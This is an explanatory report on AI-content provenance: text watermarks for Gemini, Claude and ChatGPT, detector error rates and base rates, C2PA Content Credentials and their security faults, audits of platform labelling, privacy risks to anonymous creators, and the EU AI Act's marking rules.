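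### Google's live test

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested it on Gemini users. It sent a random share of their questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

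In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The live test is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about whether the watermark causes mistakes that users would miss, such as a wrong figure in a long answer. Google ran the test and published only the totals, so nobody else can check the analysis. The smaller test used a model anyone can download, and Google published the ratings.

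Google has been less open with its detector. In November 2025 it was available only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025).

### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI had developed a text watermark by then but had not released it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal story, which reported that the tool had been ready to release for about a year.

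OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a post updated the same day, called the method highly accurate but gave reasons for continuing to research alternatives. Bad actors could easily get around it. It might stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid because English is not their first language. With enough text to check, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations.

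Detectors that guess from style can mistake a person's own plain English for a machine's, and studies have found that they flag non-native writers more often. A watermark detector looks for a key and ignores style, so it should not make that mistake. The harm would come from a teacher or employer who treated correctly detected AI use as cheating. OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers was therefore reasonable, but withholding the watermark left schools with the style-based detectors, which are worse for the same people.

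### Anthropic's announcement and the reaction

Anthropic disclosed its watermark in a help-desk article on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). New Claude models would watermark their text worldwide to comply with the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that the watermark had no visible label and could not be switched off.

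Within days, thousands of people were arguing about the change online, and the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* at one point carried a headline quoting a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". Announcing the change on a help page probably made the reaction worse, since many users must have learned of it from the press or from angry users.

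Nemecek and colleagues sort the users' complaints into four claims: the watermark makes the text worse, especially code; it secretly identifies the user; it is easy to remove and therefore useless; and it is impossible to remove. The last two contradict each other, and research on this type of watermark supports neither. Light editing usually leaves enough of the mark to detect in a long passage, while a full rewrite removes it.

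Anthropic published longer answers on 14 August:

- **Quality.** Its internal tests had found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It gave no figures from these tests and referred readers to Google's.
- **Code.** The watermark does not apply where the code has to be exact. It can apply where the wording is arbitrary, such as in a programmer's comments.
- **Privacy.** Neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could reveal the user, their organisation or their chats.
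- **Cost.** The watermark uses no extra tokens, so Claude costs the same to use.
- **Countries outside the EU.** Anthropic did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

Another worry, raised in Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, was that a communications team could mark a press release it wrote itself as AI-generated just by having Claude tidy it up. Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, it may make too few changes for a detector to notice.

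This answer is convincing for proofreading but not for translation. If a Portuguese novelist has Claude translate her book into English, Claude chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark. The detector cannot distinguish the translation from a book that Claude made up. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

### An independent test of the method

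Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University could not test the watermark in Claude because they had neither the key nor unmarked replies from the same model. They tested Google's published code on two publicly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the neutral setting.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first two answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third had no watermark and a different seed, which showed how much answers vary with the seed alone. The researchers did the same with 364 programming problems, generating ten programs per problem for each version.

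They decided beforehand how large a difference they would treat as negligible. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, could change by up to 5 percent. An AI judge that was not told which answer was watermarked could choose the watermarked one between 45 and 55 percent of the time. The share of programs that passed their tests could change by up to five percentage points.

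| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with only a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's win rate for watermarked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that passed, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
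| Detector's ability to separate prose (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Detector's ability to separate code (same scale) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new random seed did, and the judge rated most pairs as ties.

The code results are less reassuring. Gemma did equally well with and without the watermark, but Llama's pass rate fell by 3.1 points, a loss of about one in 20 programs that would otherwise have worked. The margin of error excluded zero and extended slightly beyond the five-point limit, so by their own standard the researchers had not shown that the watermark was harmless on that model. They call the public's scepticism about quality "largely disproportionate", which is fair for prose but overstates the case a little for code.

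The neutral setting preserves the model's probabilities only on average over all possible keys, which may explain Llama's result. A particular key could by chance lead to wrong answers on some of the 364 problems. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the loss is real.

The detector hardly did better than guessing on code. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most programs were also short. The main problem with watermarking code is therefore that the mark is often absent, which matters more to a company legally required to mark its output than to a programmer.

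The detector also worked only modestly well on prose, missing about three in five passages at 200 tokens, the length above which the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for a text watermark. These figures may not apply to Claude, which is far more capable than either model tested and may assign higher probabilities to the words it picks. The researchers tested only English and scored passages by the simple average, although Google also offers a trained detector.

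### Which claims outsiders can test

The study's main argument is that people should stop treating evidence about SynthID-Text as evidence about Claude. Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims by who could settle them. The main ones are:

| Claim about Claude's watermark | What it would take to test it |
|---|---|
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Claude's ordinary output, which anyone can inspect |
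| It does not reduce quality | Matching replies from Claude with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can supply |
| It survives light editing | Access to Anthropic's detector, preferably with a numerical score |
| It rarely flags human writing that Claude has lightly edited | The same |
| It cannot identify a user | An independent audit of how Anthropic creates and assigns its keys |

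Outsiders have tested the first claim, and their results supported it. They can also test quality and resistance to editing on other models, as the researchers did for quality, but the results would not show how strongly Anthropic applies the watermark. Anthropic might also switch the watermark off where the model has little choice about what to write next. Its statement about exact code could describe such a cut-off, or it could mean only that the watermark has no effect on such code.

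The claim about identity is the hardest to check. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company could still identify a large customer by giving each one a different key and testing a leaked document against every key to see whose matched. This would contradict Anthropic's assurance, and there is no evidence that Anthropic does it. Outsiders could not tell from the text, however, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their case without an audit.

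Nemecek and colleagues want companies to disclose their settings and to release matching replies and a detector that gives a score. A company could do this alone, and the researchers argue that it would cost little and reveal nothing about the key. They also call for accredited auditors, a shared test procedure, and a common way to submit a text to every company's detector, none of which one company can set up by itself.

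Companies have some good reasons to limit access to detectors. A public detector could help people evade it, and the public might treat an uncertain result as proof. These are reasons to vet a detector's users, but they don't justify keeping its error rates secret.

### The detector and the older models since August

In August, Anthropic promised a detection interface "soon". By the start of December it had one in private preview, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, police, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that have to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date. Most Claude users still cannot check text for the watermark, as was the case in November when Stellman (2026) published *Claude Watermarks Your Words,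 and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

Approved researchers could use the preview to answer some of the questions that Nemecek and colleagues raised in September. For example, they could count how many of a hundred human essays the detector flags after Claude proofreads them. To test quality, they would still need unmarked text from the same model.

Anthropic has moved faster on older models. Those already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. An earlier version of Anthropic's list showed gaps for several of them, but the current version shows text watermarks for all 19 models in Anthropic's own products, as far back as Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six older models with some developer settings. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* explains that companies can add a watermark to old models without retraining them because it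 changes only how the software picks each word.

OpenAI changed its position in October. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, applies to ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex only in the EU, although business customers anywhere can opt in. OpenAI therefore has at least a rough way to limit a watermark by region, which Anthropic said in August it did not have.

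OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is opening its detector to researchers first. OpenAI has published results showing that, with a target of 1 percent false positives, the detector finds about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages, and that the rate falls to 17 percent if a quarter of the words change (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The 80 percent rate is about twice what Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at that length, though with different models and a different detector. The drop to 17 percent suggests that a negative result means little for edited text.

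### When marked text is rare

Schools and newsrooms can now apply to use Anthropic's detector, so more people will have to interpret its results. The likelihood that a flagged text is AI-generated depends on what share of the texts being checked carry the watermark, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent does not mean the likelihood is 99 percent.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages with a detector that finds 80 percent of the marked ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

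| Marked passages among the 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 93% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when only 100 passages are watermarked, more than half of the students it flags did nothing to cause the flag.

Marked text can be rare even where AI use is common, because each detector recognises only its own company's watermark. If most students use ChatGPT, few essays will carry Claude's mark. The university could run several companies' detectors, but each one would add false positives. With five detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 1 percent, nearly 5 percent of unmarked essays would get at least one false flag.

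The university could demand stronger evidence before flagging a text, but it would then miss more marked text. In the one-round example with two equally likely words, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would find about 57 percent of marked 100-token passages. If the university allowed only one false flag in 10,000 unmarked passages, the detector would find about 10 percent of the marked ones. Under the same limit it would find about 91 percent of marked 400-token passages, so the stricter rule is practical only for longer texts.

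Testing a second essay by the same student also helps. In the third row of the table, a flagged passage has about a 45 percent chance of being marked. If the second essay is also flagged, the chance rises to about 98 percent, assuming that a student who used the chatbot once used it both times. Even then, the university would know only that the chatbot was involved, because the student might have written both essays in Spanish and had the chatbot translate them.

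Google's published detector can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no, and Delbianco and colleagues also recommend an inconclusive category. Such a category would spare some people a false accusation, provided that the teacher does not treat an uncertain result as a sign of probable guilt.

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI text there is on a whole platform than to judging individual texts. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. This approach works in the third row, even though most of the detector's 179 flags are wrong. An analyst who knows the error rates can subtract the 100 false flags expected if all 10,000 passages were unmarked, then divide the remaining 79 by 0.79, the difference between the flag rates for marked and unmarked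 passages. This gives the correct total of about 100 marked passages.

Making this estimate does not involve accusing anyone, but it requires accurate error rates for the kind of text on the platform, including text that people have edited. In September, Nemecek and colleagues found that no company with a deployed text watermark had disclosed how it calibrated its detector or how often the detector was wrong at scale.

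## Content Credentials, and what platforms do with them

An image file can store information alongside the picture, unlike plain text, where a watermark has to be in the choice of words. Most photos already include details such as the camera model and the date, but anyone can change those with free software. Content Credentials are a signed record in the file, and software can detect whether someone has altered it.

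The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the Content Credentials standard. The coalition grew out of earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok have joined it.

### How the record works

Suppose a man asks an image generator for a photo of a flooded high street. Before he receives it, the company's software adds a record to the file. The terms here come from the coalition's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*:

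1. **Assertions.** The software writes a series of statements about the picture, for example that an AI model created it and which company runs the model.
2. **Hash.** It computes a hash of the image data, the same kind of exact fingerprint that researchers used to search LAION-5B, and adds it to the record. This ties the record to one particular picture.
3. **Claim.** It gathers the assertions into a single document, called the claim.
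4. **Signature.** It signs the claim with the company's private key and attaches a certificate, which names the company and contains the matching public key.

If the man then crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor can add its own signed statement about the crop.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how signing works. The company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a hash of 4, it computes 4⁷ and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the original hash. If someone swaps in a picture with a hash of 5, the check fails. To sign the new hash, a forger would need the secret 7, which they could work out by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and no publicly known method can factor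 those in a practical amount of time.

The software that verifies a picture recomputes the hash, tests the signature and checks whether a recognised authority issued the certificate. It needs the last step because anyone can create a key and put a news agency's name on the certificate. C2PA therefore maintains a list of authorities it trusts to issue certificates.

### What a valid signature proves

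A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene is real. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so they have no obvious reason to understate what the standard can do.

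A signer can also lie or make a mistake. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a record claiming human authorship can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated every pixel. Photographer Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image.

Even an honest record can mislead people if a platform reduces it to a short label. Suppose a woman uses an AI tool to remove a litter bin from the corner of her real photo of a flood. Her editing software records the use of AI, and a platform that turns this into an "AI-generated" label would lead viewers to think there was no flood. Someone could also make such an edit on purpose to discredit a genuine picture. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and they want tools for checking records to show which part of the picture changed.

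### Holes in the standard

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues summarised what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They found several faults in how the standard uses cryptography, but did not object to the underlying cryptography itself.

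In November 2025, Nikon revoked the certificate of a camera that had signed an AI image. The image should then have failed any later check, but months afterwards an Adobe tool still reported its signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The Content Credentials standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because the permitted method involves asking a server about a specific certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would be more private, but the standard forbids it.

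Privacy also explains a second fault. The standard lets a device leave some data, such as the location, outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro does this. The researchers changed the location in one of its photos, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that an attacker could replace a record's timestamp, because the signed data does not refer to it.

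Provenance records can also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law, however, requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right wherever someone has a strong motive to forge a record. The faults matter less for an AI label in a social feed, since anyone who wants to hide a picture's origin can simply remove the record. The researchers report that Google's phone and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

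### How an upload loses the record

When the man posts his flood picture, the platform usually compresses it and makes copies in several sizes. Each copy is a new file, which lacks the record unless the platform's software copies it over. Even then, the old hash would not match the new image data, so the platform would have to sign a new record that refers to the old one. A screenshot also lacks the record, because the phone makes a new file from what is on the screen.

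A platform could still label the picture if its software read the record before compressing the file and stored the result in the platform's own database. Viewers would then see a label but couldn't inspect the record behind it.

A watermark in the pixels can serve as a backup when a picture arrives without a record. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods, including a family called spread spectrum. In a simple version, a secret key determines a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The software adds the pattern to the picture's brightness values, which run from 0 to 255, so each pixel becomes one step lighter or darker, a change people do not notice.

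To find the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the pattern and averages over all the pixels. The answer should be about 0 for an unmarked picture and about 1 for a marked one. As with a text watermark, a z-score gives the strength of the evidence:

*z* = *a*√*N*/*σ*

Here *a* is the strength of the mark (1 in this case), *N* is the number of pixels and *σ* is how much the brightness varies across the picture. With a million pixels and a typical *σ* of 50, *z* is 20, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, *z* is still 10, provided the detector can line up the pattern.

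A backup also has to carry an identification number, so that software can look up the lost record online. If designers divide the million pixels among the 64 bits of such a number, each bit gets 15,625 pixels and a z-score of only 2.5. The detector would misread about 0.6 percent of the bits, and about a third of all numbers would contain at least one error. Designers therefore add redundant bits so the detector can correct errors.

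Young and colleagues recommend this combination of a signed record and a watermark that leads back to it. If the record names a camera but the watermark belongs to an image generator, the conflict gives a reviewer "a concrete reason to investigate" (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

According to Cao and colleagues, attackers can erase a watermark by running the picture through another generative model, or fake a picture's origin by copying a watermark onto it from another picture. Making the detector public makes removal easier, because an attacker can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

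### One Sora video on eight platforms

In October 2025 journalists at The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials. These included the phrase "Created using Generative AI" and named OpenAI as the issuer. The journalists then posted the clip to eight social platforms using the default settings.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight apps removed the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to click to open the description that contained it.

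A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time and that Content Credentials were one part of the company's approach. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

One video is a small sample, and the platforms had not all promised the same thing. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, so they fell short. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard. But the result on removal was the same on every platform, so a problem with that one upload is unlikely to explain it.

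OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible logo, so even a platform that read every Content Credentials record perfectly would have missed videos made with it.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

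Meta, Pinterest and TikTok provided information only on background. They did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. A missing label may therefore result from a decision about what to show users rather than a technical obstacle.

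For a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, then explained much of the pattern by comparing what each generator writes into its files with what each platform reads. The results of the two analyses fit together like this:

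| Platform | Share labelled | OpenAI content | Google content | Meta AI content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labelled |
| YouTube | About half | All | Not given | None |
| TikTok | About a third | Not given | Not given | None |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | Apparently none | Apparently none | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67 percent, the score a platform would get by recognising two of the three companies' content if the test used equal amounts from each. Most of the results for these two platforms were predictable from the file formats, although Indicator described posting as a "slot machine".

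### Whose failure it was

One failure came from Meta's AI image generator, which did not add Content Credentials even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The tool instead recorded the picture's origin in an older, unsigned metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read.

Meta's platform Instagram also failed to recognize some AI-generated pictures. It seems to have read the older field and ignored C2PA records, so it missed pictures whose records identified them as AI-generated. It also missed some of Meta's own pictures, even though they had the older field.

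Responsibility for the gap between Google and Pinterest is harder to assign. Google and OpenAI both attached C2PA records but followed different versions of the standard, and Pinterest's software could read only the simpler version, which OpenAI used. Pinterest could have supported both versions, or Google could have written a record that more platforms could read. The IPTC recommends that every generator write both the C2PA record and the older field. Doing so would probably have helped Instagram and LinkedIn considerably without requiring them to change anything.

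Both audits covered the easiest case, in which a well-known company makes the picture and the person posting it does nothing to hide its origin. The labelling rate for deliberate deception must be far lower, since a deceiver can take a screenshot first or use a generator that adds no marks. The results also do not show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs, since a platform that labelled everything would have scored 100 percent.

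Dedicated detection tools are a separate matter from platform labels, and researchers have counted which generators offer one.

### Changes since March 2026

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July and said it had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). That total includes labels that creators added themselves, and we can't tell what share of AI videos TikTok catches without knowing how many are on the platform. In Indicator's test in March, TikTok caught about a third.

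In November, X showed advertisers a trial of automated labels that explain how a post used AI and why the system flagged it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the company hopes creators who dispute a label will provide details that help train the system.

Meta changed its rules for Instagram and Facebook on 2 December. Users already had to label realistic AI content, but Meta will now stop recommending such content if it detects that the label is missing, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that creators will receive a notice and can regain recommendations by adding the label or asking for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will lose recommendations to new audiences. The rule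 does not cover obviously unreal content or minor edits.

Meta admits that its systems "may not always get this right". A photographer whose real picture looks too polished could lose much of her audience until someone reviews the case. Penalising posts also requires better detection than labelling them, and in March Instagram recognised only one in seven AI images. Meta could wrongly flag fewer real pictures and miss fewer AI images by reading C2PA records, at least for pictures that still have them. Nobody outside the company has yet tested how well the new enforcement works.

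### Names that travel with files

The human rights organisation WITNESS helps activists document abuses on video. It belongs to C2PA and supports provenance technology, but worries that credentials could expose the people who most need to stay anonymous. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva in July 2026, examines seven scenarios of misuse.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a report about the risk to anonymous sources. The report describes a documentary filmmaker who installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously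 to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

The filmmaker is fictional and has not used AI. A default setting and a menu that few people read are enough to cause her problem, without any hacking.

C2PA's basic record does not have to identify the person who made the picture, and the C2PA implementation guide describes the standard as designed for "opt-in" adoption. Names go in a separate add-on by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), whose *Identity Assertion* describes it as a signed link between a named person or organisation and statements in the record. The C2PA standard also lets people remove some assertions later. C2PA has assessed possible harms, drawing partly on consultations by WITNESS (C2PA's harms modelling document).

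This answer is good for the standard but weaker for products, since C2PA's rules never required the filmmaker to give her name, yet her software attached it anyway. WITNESS also fears that a government could require journalists to register their identity before they can publish with valid credentials. This would require no change to the specification, which already allows credentials to include identity.

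Checking a picture's credentials can also expose viewers by leaving a trace of who looked at it, for example when the checking software contacts a server about the certificate. The faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found show that the obvious remedies reduce security, since the standard weakened revocation checks and left locations unprotected partly for privacy.

In *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), Paquin, a co-author of the Microsoft report, explores more precise remedies, which range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. The paper considers a photographer who documents abuses and wants viewers to know which news agency she works for, but not who she is. The agency does not want to be able to identify her either, so that nobody can force it to. A newsroom could also strip personal details from a file before publishing it, but this would not protect a photographer if a border guard copied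 the original file from her laptop.

Most platforms now delete the whole record on upload, which would delete the filmmaker's name as well. If they begin to preserve complete records, as many advocates of provenance want, they could make the problem worse. They will need to separate the statement that AI made a picture from the statement that a particular person did.

### The strength of the signature

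A credential's security depends on its signature algorithm. If someone found a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, they could derive a camera maker's private key from its certificate and sign any picture in the company's name. The forgery would pass every check. Revoking the certificate would not be enough, because a replacement that used the same algorithm would have the same weakness.

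C2PA (2025) explains that it deliberately built its standard on existing technology that had survived years of testing. One of the signature methods it relies on is ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, according to imgkey's *Specifications index*. Using established methods is safer than inventing new ones, but a flaw in a common algorithm would affect Content Credentials along with much of the internet.

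A joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 makes this concern more than theoretical. Researchers at each company had independently found flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are not new. According to the companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government about the flaws, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

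The statement does not specify which algorithms are affected, whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both, or how much work an attack would take. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement does not mention C2PA or Content Credentials. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

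So it does not follow that anyone can now forge Content Credentials. However, the companies' assurance about NIST's post-quantum standards does not cover ECDSA, which is not one of them.

Moving Content Credentials to a post-quantum algorithm would take longer than moving a website. C2PA would have to approve the algorithm, every checking tool would have to support it, and camera makers would have to update devices that people already own. Pictures signed before the change would keep their old signatures. A news agency could protect its archive by having the files signed again before the old algorithm failed, but if it did fail, the signature on a photo on someone's old phone would probably no longer prove anything.

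## The EU and California rules on marking and detecting AI content

Until recently, companies could choose whether to put a watermark or a signed record on the pictures their AI generated. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required marks on AI-generated content, and California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same day. Both laws also require companies to make the marks detectable, so outsiders can test compliance.

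### Who marks and who labels

Article 50 gives providers and deployers different duties. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can identify the content as AI-made or AI-altered by reading the mark. The marking techniques must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover systems that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

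Deployers must clearly label AI content if it is a deepfake or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

Suppose a newspaper uses an image generator to show a flooded high street and a chatbot to write up a council meeting. The developers of the two systems must put hidden marks in the picture and the article. The newspaper must label the picture, but it can leave the article unlabelled if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility.

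Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out the details. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The first section is for providers and the second is for deployers.

Under the second section, a label must show the letters "AI" and be noticeable without a click. YouTube's notice on The Washington Post's Sora video would not have met that standard, because viewers had to open the description to see it. An audio-only deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start or, for now, another audible signal that the deployer explains to the public.

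The EU offers free icons, including one for generated and one for modified content. In user tests in several countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". Distinguishing modified from generated content would help the woman who used AI to remove a litter bin from her real flood photo, but deployers may leave this distinction out.

The exception for reviewed text is hard to enforce. A deployer without established editorial rules must adopt a review policy and name whoever is responsible, but does not have to document the review of any particular article. A watermark could show that a chatbot wrote the council report, but not whether an editor read it before publication.

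### One layer or two

The code requires different marks for different kinds of content:

| Content | Required marks |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | A signed record in the file and a watermark |
| Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, of more than 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Free-form text of less than 200 tokens | None |

The drafters concluded that no single technique meets all four of Article 50's requirements for content that can spread online. A screenshot removes the signed record, and reading a watermark usually requires the company's own detector. The code mentions "relevant standards" for signed records, which IPTC (2026) interprets as including C2PA.

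Free-form text has nowhere to store a record, so it needs only the watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 tokens as the threshold because current techniques have "at least a basic level of reliability" from that length. In an independent test, Google's published method detected only 39 percent of watermarked passages at 200 tokens.

A company may also keep a log of its system's output and check suspicious text against it. Logging could work much better than a watermark for detecting exact copies, but the company would have to store what its chatbot wrote. The code therefore treats logging as an optional extra, requires limits on how long companies keep the text, and gives users control over what goes into the log.

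Marks should survive ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, printing and scanning, or paraphrasing. Providers must also test them against deliberate attacks. But the code sets no minimum detection rate. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detection rate is 17 percent after a quarter of the words change. That does not automatically break the rules, because providers only have to do what is technically feasible.

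### Preserving other companies' marks

When a user uploads a picture for editing, a provider that has signed the code must preserve the picture's signed record where feasible. The provider's terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing such records, except for purposes such as security research. The provider must not sell or promote tools for removing marks.

Platforms have much more freedom, because the code only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve the records in what people post. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the Sora video's record, and doing so today would not break this part of the code. Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the section for providers, but that does not oblige YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn to keep the record on an upload.

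### Free detectors

Signatories must provide a free way to check whether their system made or altered a piece of content. They can run an online service, release software, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, researchers and several other groups always get free access with no limit on requests.

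Companies must let the public use the detector for any content the public may see. The main exception is for watermarks in free-form text, where companies may restrict detectors to vetted experts because the results are less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started with restricted access for these detectors. OpenAI already offers public tools for images and audio, according to its post on its approach to EU text provenance rules.

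Under the code, a detection service must also delete an uploaded file immediately after the check and may not use it for anything unrelated. This is important for a journalist checking an unpublished video from a source, for example. The service must report which kind of mark it found and, on request, provide a signed copy of the result, which the journalist could show to an editor or a court.

If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. A company that closes down must give the authorities any detector it developed. Without this rule, a start-up's bankruptcy could leave no way to identify millions of pictures from their watermarks.

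### Finding the right detector by February 2027

A family that receives the flood picture in a group chat doesn't know which company's AI might have made it. Even with free detectors, they might have to upload it to a dozen websites. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can choose from several methods:

- **A common access method.** One tool sends the picture to the relevant companies' detectors and interprets their answers.
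- **A signpost.** A publicly readable mark in the picture tells software which company's detector to use.
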